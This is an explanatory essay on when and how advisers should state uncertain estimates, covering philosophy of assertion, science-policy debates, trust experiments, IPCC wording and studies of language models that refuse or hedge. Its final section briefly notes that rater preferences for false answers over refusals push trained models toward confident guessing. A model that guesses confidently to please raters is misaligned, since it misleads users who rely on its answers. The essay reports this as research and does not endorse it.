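When an adviser has nothing to add, "I've only read the article you sent me" is more useful than "I don't know", because the listener learns why the adviser doesn't know. Whether an adviser has anything to add depends on who is asking. The reader who described the 10-to-50-pound box imagined that he had skimmed a paper proposing a new cure. If someone who rarely thinks about medicine asked him whether it worked, he would explain how unlikely such cures are to work and how unreliable this sort of research tends to be, but he would tell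 an expert "I don't know", because the expert would already know all that.

An expert's "I don't know" can be informative too. Another commenter imagined someone who knows far more than the listener about voting systems but still can't say whether a proposed one would be better. The listener should conclude that they don't know either. The expert's answer is informative in this way only if the listener realises that the expert has studied the question and found it hard.

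### Numbers that listeners misread

One commenter worried that a listener who hears "55%" may treat it as 75%, and concluded that it would be better to say "I don't know". The Brier score supports this if 55% is the right credence and the listener would otherwise stay at 50%. The added penalty for using the wrong probability is the square of the gap, and 75% is 20 percentage points away from 55%, while 50% is only 5 points away.

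But if the listener had started at 20%, silence would leave them 35 points away, and even the exaggerated 75% would be an improvement. Exaggeration also distorts confident estimates less. If the adviser's credence is 90%, a listener who takes it for certainty is 10 points out, compared with 40 for one who stays at 50%. The risk of exaggeration therefore justifies silence mainly when the estimate is close to what the listener already thinks and so would add little.

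Before staying silent, the adviser can try qualifying the estimate. A commenter recommended phrases such as "I'm making this up, but" and reported that they considerably reduce how certain he sounds. That is only one person's impression, but the phrases take almost no effort to try.

A number can also anchor listeners, pulling their own estimates towards it before they have thought about the question. To prevent this, the adviser can ask what the listener thinks before giving the number.

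Another danger is that the listener counts the same evidence twice. One commenter suggested that an adviser could tell someone who knows probability theory, "I believe x, based on three signals of 5:1 in favour". Each signal is five times as likely if x is true as if it is false. If the signals are independent, they should move someone from even odds to 125:1.

Now suppose the listener has already heard one of the three signals and is at 5:1. If they don't realise that the adviser's estimate includes it, they will multiply by 125 and reach 625:1, when the three signals together justify only 125:1. Saying nothing would prevent this mistake, but the listener would miss the two signals they hadn't heard. It is better for the adviser to say where the evidence came from. The commenter admitted that talk of signals is gibberish to most people, but an adviser can explain the overlap by saying "three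 people told me, and one of them was Sam".

An adviser who hasn't finished an estimate can rarely justify doing more than delaying it. Saying "not yet" spares the adviser from defending a figure they gave too early, but a listener who can't wait is better off with an interim report like Una's.

### Estimates that change the outcome

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if nobody says anything about it. If the regulator announces that the chance is x, some customers will withdraw their money, and the real chance will become 0.05 + 0.8x. Announcing 5% would raise it to 9%, which would make the announcement wrong. The only announcement that would turn out to be accurate is 25%, because

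0.05 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25

So publishing an accurate estimate would make the bank five times as likely to fail. Qualifying the estimate doesn't help, since customers may rush to withdraw their money after hearing "somewhere between 5% and 40%" or "this is only a rough guess".

This is the best reason for withholding an estimate, and it has little to do with uncertainty, since it would apply however good the regulator's estimate was. It justifies keeping the estimate only from people whose reaction would do the damage. The regulator can still tell the central bank, which may be able to lend the bank money. Sometimes people's reaction is a reason to publish, as when a forecast of deaths in a flood turns out too high because people heard it and left.

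Keeping an estimate back also takes planning. If the regulator usually assures people that sound banks are sound, saying "no comment" about another bank will alarm them as much as a number would. To avoid this, the regulator would have to refuse to comment on any bank, including the sound ones.

### A box with a 70-pound limit

High stakes can make an adviser reluctant to give an estimate that might be wrong. The example of the box shows how to handle this. Its owner is 95% sure that it weighs between 10 and 50 pounds, but would say "I don't know" if asked only what it weighs. That answer is fine if the person asking is just curious or can easily ask again.

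He says he is 95% sure the box weighs less than 70 pounds, the courier's limit, which is cautious. His 95% covers only weights between 10 and 50 pounds. The other 5% includes weights under 10 pounds and between 50 and 70, which are also within the limit, so he should be more than 95% sure that the courier will accept the box.

Finally, he imagined that the mafia would kill the sender if the shipment went wrong. He would then answer "the scale's in the bathroom", because 95% confidence would no longer be enough.

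Suppose weighing the box takes $2 worth of the sender's time, a rejected parcel costs $20, and the risk of rejection is 5%. Skipping the scale then has an expected cost of $1, so the sender shouldn't bother weighing the box. Weighing becomes worthwhile once a rejection would cost more than $40. If a life is at stake, the sender should weigh the box without doing this calculation.

The scale is more useful to the sender than the estimate, so an owner who points to it isn't keeping back anything the sender needs. Without a scale, the sender would still have to decide whether to send the box as it is, split it into two parcels or find some other way to deliver it, and the 95% would be the best information available. High stakes are a good reason to look for something more reliable than an estimate, but if nothing more reliable exists, they make the estimate more valuable.

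### Saying enough

The owner's three answers fit the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of conversation. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposed that people expect each other to contribute whatever the purpose of a conversation requires. He divided this expectation into maxims. Under Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose requires, and perhaps no more so. Under Quality, they shouldn't say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for. They should also be relevant and clear.

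These maxims can conflict. In one of Grice's examples, A is planning a holiday in France, wants to visit a friend, C, and asks B where C lives. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This isn't informative enough for A's purpose, but B doesn't know enough to be more specific. A can therefore work out that B doesn't know the town. A listener can learn from a vague answer like this both what the speaker knows and what the speaker doesn't know.

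Mentioning the courier tells the owner of the box how much information the conversation requires. But Grice also noticed that people often give information, as they give money, without knowing how the recipient will use it. That is a reason for the owner to start with a better answer than "I don't know". "I'm not sure, but probably between 10 and 50 pounds" takes a moment longer to say and would have answered the courier question before anyone asked it.

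The same expectations make it hard to withhold an estimate honestly. If B knew the town and still said "Somewhere in the South of France", the sentence would be true, but A would wrongly conclude that B didn't know the town. X's employee misleads his boss in the same way if he says "I don't know" when he thinks the plan will probably fail. Grice contrasts quietly breaking a maxim with openly opting out, as in "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed". An adviser who opts out withholds the estimate without pretending not to have one.

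But opting out can give the estimate away. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writing a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job says only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Readers know the teacher could have said more, so they infer that the student is no good at philosophy. Listeners may draw a similar conclusion from an adviser's "I'd rather not say", and may guess something worse than the truth.

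Saying too much can also mislead, since listeners may assume that extra detail is there for a reason. For example, "63.7%" suggests a calculation, even if the speaker made the number up.

### "It's a loser" and "it's probably a loser"

The maxim of Quality requires adequate evidence but doesn't specify how much is adequate. Timothy Williamson's answer is that one must assert only what one knows. In *Knowing and asserting*, he looked for the rules that define assertion, much as the rules of chess define chess. He compares asserting something without knowing it to giving an order without the authority to give it.

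*Knowledge Norms*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects the evidence for this view. People respond to flat statements by asking "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know. It also sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", although both halves could be true.

Lotteries provide more evidence. Suppose you have one of 20 million tickets and only one will win. *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) observes that it seems fine to say "It's probably a loser", or even "It's quite certain that it's a loser", but not "It's a loser". The speaker in *Probability and Assertion* agrees that his ticket probably won't win but denies that it won't win, because someone has to win and it might be him.

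A confidence threshold can't easily explain this. People who have read a timetable will say "the train leaves at 9:05", though the chance of a cancellation or a misprint is far greater than one in 20 million. Williamson's supporters say that someone can learn when a train leaves by reading a timetable, but can't know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose.

Critics find this standard too strict. Someone with excellent evidence who turns out to be wrong seems to have done nothing improper. Williamson's supporters reply that the person broke the rule but has a good excuse. The main alternatives each have a case that favours them:

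| What asserting a claim requires | A case in its favour |
| --- | --- |
| The claim is true | A prediction that nobody could have known, but that comes true |
| It is reasonable to believe the claim | A speaker who sees that the evidence is strong but can't bring herself to believe it |
| The speaker is certain | "It's raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds wrong |
| It depends on the context | In a philosophy seminar, people assert things they could hardly claim to know |

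According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, some philosophers think that different rules for assertion apply in different contexts, while others propose a single rule whose standard can be stricter or looser.

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) go much further and hold that people may sometimes assert what they think is probably false. In one of their cases, Claire has 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Asked who will win, someone replies, "It'll be Claire." The reply seems fine, though Claire's chance is only 25%. In another case, a game show contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began, is told to guess, and answers, "The war started in 1760."

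Mandelkern and Dorst explain these cases as a tradeoff between accuracy and informativeness. "Someone with a ticket will win" is certain to be true but gives the listener no useful information. "It'll be Claire" is probably false, but it names the most likely winner.

Their examples sound natural because everyone present knows that nobody can be sure. An adviser can't assume the listener knows this. If it's acceptable to say "It'll be Claire" with either 25% or 99% confidence, a listener about to bet on Claire can't tell how confident the speaker is.

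Adding "probably" can avoid this problem in two ways. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) illustrates them with the sentence "Jane probably left the party." In reply to "Who probably left the party?", the sentence is a claim about probability, and someone could dispute it by saying that Jane is unlikely to have left. In reply to "Who left the party?", it puts forward the claim that Jane left, but with less commitment than a flat statement, and someone could object, "That's false. Only Jack left."

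Both readings explain why it is acceptable to say that the lottery ticket will "probably" lose. On one reading, you know that the ticket is very likely to lose, even though you don't know that it will. On the other, you put forward the claim that it will lose while signalling that you don't know it.

Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* argues that the same qualification changes what a hearer is entitled to believe and reduces the speaker's responsibility. If X's employee says "it will probably fail" and the project succeeds, the boss can't fairly treat him as if he had ruled success out. The employee gets some of the protection he wanted from silence, and the boss still gets the estimate. However, someone who says "probably" about everything takes very little responsibility for anything. Stating probabilities as numbers makes it harder to avoid responsibility this way, because others can check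 the speaker's calibration.

### Vaccine for children and for monkeys

Scientists who advise others have to decide whether to assert a claim or report how probable it is. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts how philosophers once tried to keep values out of the justification of scientific claims, leaving only reason and evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this was impossible.

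Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but the evidence never completely verifies one. To accept a hypothesis, they must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

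Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the necessary confidence depends on the stakes, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. In his example, a doctor wants to give children a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch is 99% likely to be safe, the vet needs 95% and the doctor needs 99.99%. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe, the doctor may use a vaccine that is too risky for children. If the scientist rejects it, the vet loses a vaccine that was good enough. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it rejects hypotheses that are probable enough for less demanding uses.

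If the scientist reports "99%", both can decide for themselves. The problem is worse for laws of nature, which people apply in countless situations where errors have different consequences.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so has made another value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. He wrote that these problems might be fatal to his proposal, but that they couldn't save the view that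 scientists accept hypotheses.

Jeffrey's reply works for having a credence. People can be 99% confident that a vaccine is safe without accepting a further claim about its probability, just as they can believe that it is raining without concluding that they believe it. But an adviser also has to report a number, which means deciding when to stop testing. Suppose every vial tested has been clean, and the scientist began by treating every rate of contamination as equally likely. By the rule used earlier for coins, the chance that the next vial is clean is 101/102, or 99.0%, after 100 vials and 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%, after 1,000. Stopping at 100 means judging that more tests aren't worth doing, and that depends partly on who will receive the vaccine.

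Rudner is therefore right that values affect the number. But if the scientist reports "99%, from 100 vials, all clean", the doctor can ask for another 900 tests. A listener can't so easily undo the value judgment behind a bare "safe" or "unsafe". This is a good reason to prefer Jeffrey's policy, even if it doesn't remove every value judgment.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Her version relies partly on the format in which they have to report their results. Suppose a form offers only "unlikely" (below 33%), "uncertain" (33% to 66%) and "likely" (above 66%), and an adviser's evidence supports anything from 60% to 70%. "Uncertain" and "likely" fit about equally well, so the adviser has to consider whether a false alarm or false reassurance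 would be worse. If the form has room for comments, the adviser can also write "60% to 70%".

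## How do people respond to estimates, ranges and admissions of ignorance?

Many scientists, doctors and journalists worry that people will take a range such as "60% to 70%" as a sign of incompetence, and they leave uncertainty out of what they tell the public. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

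In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines the four online experiments and shows how much average ratings differed, in standard deviations, from those of people who saw only the estimate. A difference of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

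| Rating | Estimate with a range | Estimate that "could be higher or lower" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the typical reader of the bare estimate trusted the number more than did 71% of those who read the sentence and 56% of those who saw the range. Both figures would be 50% if the sentence and the range had no effect on trust.

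The range gave readers more information than the verbal statement did, so the comparison doesn't only test numbers against words. The range ran less than 5% either side of the unemployment estimate, while people who read only that the figure could be higher or lower may have imagined a much bigger error. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that some loss of trust in the number is reasonable if readers had assumed it was exact. Trust in the source matters more to an adviser, and the range had almost no effect on it.

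But people rated the unemployment figure as about equally uncertain when the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range. Adding only the word "estimated" did not change how uncertain a figure seemed. Small changes in format had inconsistent effects. In one experiment, "116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust in the number while "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not, although they mean the same thing. In the next experiment, which used migration figures, neither format lowered trust.

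On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article reporting that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some versions added the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of those versions found the figure slightly more uncertain, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. Since the range includes 3.8%, a careful reader might have doubted whether unemployment had risen. The survey didn't measure such doubts, so it doesn't show whether the range helped readers understand the news.

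### Later studies of trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 need hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't affect trust in its source. Saying only that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust in both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, ranges also had little effect on trust when the figures were forecasts.

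The range is much more useful for planning. If 1,000 people in that age group catch the disease, a hospital manager who has seen the range knows to prepare for 100 to 340 patients, while one who has read that 17% "could be somewhat higher or lower" may prepare for 200.

Two recent reviews suggest that communicating uncertainty has an average effect on trust close to zero. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found none. The review also found no differences between subgroups of studies, but with so few studies it could easily have missed an effect as large as that of vague wording in the earlier experiments. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen,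 2025) covered 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge made communicators slightly more credible, by 0.09 standard deviations. Reporting disagreement among experts didn't affect credibility, but it made people's attitudes slightly less favourable.

An average effect near zero could result from opposite reactions that cancel out. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that admitting uncertainty lowers trust when the evidence agrees with what people already believe, and raises it when it doesn't. For example, someone who already thinks a vaccine is safe may dislike hearing that the evidence for its safety is uncertain, while a sceptic may find the same admission reassuring. The migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern. People who disliked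 immigration trusted the figures less, but uncertainty affected their trust in the same way as everyone else's. However, that experiment measured general attitudes to immigration, not whether the figures matched what people expected.

Most of these experiments measure trust minutes after people read a single message. The benefit of admitting uncertainty may come later, when a claim turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented announcement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Communicating uncertainty at the start protected against a loss of trust when the finding later changed. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar study by Batteux and colleagues, in which people learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. They lost less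 trust in the representative if the first message had expressed uncertainty.

### "I'm not sure" and "60% likely"

Admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest, but it can also make the source seem less competent to some people. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites evidence of both effects, including a study in which 66% of participants thought a source was more honest because it discussed the uncertainty in its numbers.

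In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), the psychologists Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested whether people dislike uncertain advice itself or only advisers who sound unsure of themselves. Across 11 studies, 4,806 people made forecasts with the help of advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability, gave a range or said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

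This suggests that an adviser can sound confident about an uncertain forecast. "I've compared their results this season, and I'd give the home team a 60% chance" is more useful than "I'm not sure, but maybe the home team", and it doesn't commit the adviser to anything more. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception. Participants didn't like it when advisers who seemed confident added "probably".

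Research on scientists shows a similar difference between trusting a person and trusting a result. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, ran five studies with 2,034 people. In the first, people who saw scientists as humbler tended to trust them more. But the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) reported that when a scientist described the limitations of a study's methods and results, people trusted the results less. If a study has serious limitations, people should be less sure of its results, although the newspaper says that describing them "backfired".

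### Do people make better decisions?

Listeners need to make good decisions, not just trust their adviser. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured what people did with advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In several of them, people predicted the total score of an American football game and then saw a statistical model's prediction, such as 45 points. Half also read that the total had a 75% chance of falling between 30 and 60. Each person then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and earned more money if the submitted prediction was more accurate.

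In the sports studies, people chose the model's prediction about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. The effect was in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, though often too small to be statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. For example, someone who predicted 75 points can see that 75 is well outside a range of 30 to 60.

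The model usually predicted better than the participants, so they benefited from following it more often. But ranges also made people more likely to follow advice the researchers had generated at random, which was worse than the participants' own guesses. Whether the range covered 75% or 95% of outcomes made no clear difference, which fits the earlier finding that readers pay little attention to width. A range therefore makes advice a little more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad.

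### What does "likely" mean?

Advisers who use words instead of numbers also risk being misunderstood. Van der Bles and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that people vary considerably in how they interpret "likely" and "unlikely". Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of harm is at least 75%. A reader who is told that harm is "likely" will skip the precaution if they take the word to mean 60%, but not if they take it to mean 90%.

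The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried to solve this by defining its terms:

| IPCC term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC also has a scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level based on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees. The likelihood scale roughly matches the balance of evidence, and the confidence scale its weight. A reader who hasn't seen the definitions could easily mistake "high confidence" for "very likely".

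The IPCC's 2010 guidance tells authors to state a probability only if they can determine one. If they know only that something will increase, they should say so without saying by how much. If they don't understand the processes well enough even for that, they should describe the evidence and how far it agrees, without giving a confidence level.

### The ice that the IPCC left out

In 2007, three years before that guidance, the IPCC had to decide what to say about sea level when it couldn't estimate one of the main causes of its rise. It projected that sea level in the 2090s would be 18–38 cm higher than in 1980–1999 under the lowest scenario and 26–59 cm higher under the highest, according to a table reproduced by RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists. According to the table's heading, these projections exclude "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

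Ice sheets can raise sea level by melting or by sliding into the sea. Scientists had recently seen ice shelves and ice streams thinning. Jonathan Gregory, an author of the report, told Scienceline for *The Iceflow Cometh* that some scientists suspected these were "transient effects" with causes other than global warming. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, told the magazine that the ice sheets were "a big threat" and estimated that Greenland held enough ice to raise sea level by more than 20 feet, and West Antarctica enough for about 15.

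Many newspapers reported the gap in knowledge as good news. RealClimate found articles saying that the IPCC had cut its sea-level projection from 88 cm to 59 cm, and others giving the new figure as 43 cm, which was probably the middle of the highest scenario's range. RealClimate called these reports incorrect, and a later post, RealClimate (2008), explained that uncertainty about the ice had made it impossible to set an upper limit.

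Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the IPCC in the journal *Science* in September 2007. According to Grist, their central argument was that the scientific consensus most likely underestimates future climate change, especially sea level rise. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the group responsible for the IPCC report, replied with colleagues in January 2008. They complained that the criticism was misleading, according to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), and pointed out that the report's summary discussed the missing ice in words. Oppenheimer's group answered, in a letter reposted by esciencenews (2015), that numbers in a prominent table grab readers' attention, "whereas qualifications are often ignored".

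The newspaper reports support Oppenheimer, since journalists missed a qualification in the table's heading. Solomon's side was right that the IPCC had disclosed the gap, and nobody had a reliable number to fill it. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf estimated a rise of 0.5 to 1.4 metres by 2100, but he extrapolated from the past relationship between temperature and sea level and did not model how ice flows. Even without a new estimate, the IPCC could have avoided some of the confusion by writing "26–59 cm, plus an unknown amount from faster ice flow" in the table itself.

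In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely sea-level rise of 63–101 cm by 2100 if emissions are very high. It also said that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets, and marked this outcome "low confidence". The IPCC had also said in 2007 that larger rises were possible, but gave no figure for them. With the 2021 figure, someone designing a flood barrier has a height to test it against, though the IPCC does not claim to know how probable that height is. However, readers could mistake 2 metres for the forecast.

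### When a language model says it is unsure

People seem to dislike it when a language model declines to answer, even when the alternative is a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, using true and false answers prepared in advance. Some participants saw only answers, while others also saw two or four refusals worded "I am unable to answer that question."

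Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Bare refusals averaged about 1.2, while false answers averaged roughly 3, judging from the published differences. Participants preferred false answers to refusals even though they had some sense that something was wrong with them. They rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on another five-point scale.

Giving a reason for refusing made users more satisfied when refusals were rare. With two refusals, saying that the system "couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or had "found conflicting information" raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance.

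Participants in this experiment didn't trust a system's answers more when it sometimes refused to answer. They were right not to, because half the answers were false however often the system refused. A model that refused mainly when it would have been wrong would deserve more trust, but this experiment can't show whether people would notice. Participants also had nothing to lose from a false answer, unlike someone asking about a drug dose.

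The ratings still matter because developers use people's preferences to train and compare models. If raters prefer a false answer to a refusal, training on their ratings will encourage guessing, just as tests do when they give no credit for "I don't know".

A model can also give an answer and say that it is unsure. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well. The first-person phrase resembles the one that made human advisers look worse in 2018, so a phrase that makes the speaker less credible can still help the listener, at least when the speaker is wrong.

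People may also take inconsistency as a sign of uncertainty. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. In one example, the model said that Tesla introduced its first car in 2008, then changed the year to 2006. Participants said that such contradictions affected how much they relied on its answers, but asking it follow-up questions didn't make them more accurate.

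Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays of uncertainty on 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with a model's help. The model was right on four and wrong on four. Some participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words where the model's confidence was lower. Everyone could check the model's answers by searching the web.

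| What the display showed | Effect compared with no display |
| --- | --- |
| One score for the answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each step | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking elsewhere |
| Shading on uncertain words | More agreement with the model |

None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. The study had only about 48 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The three displays also used different measures of uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only reason their results differed.

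The shading may have increased agreement because most words are easy to predict even in a false sentence, so a wrong answer with only two or three shaded words can look as though the model had high confidence in the rest. People may have done less checking of their own because the scores for each step seemed like a check that someone had already done. Less checking is a problem if the scores are unreliable, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's overconfident scores because current models often produce them.
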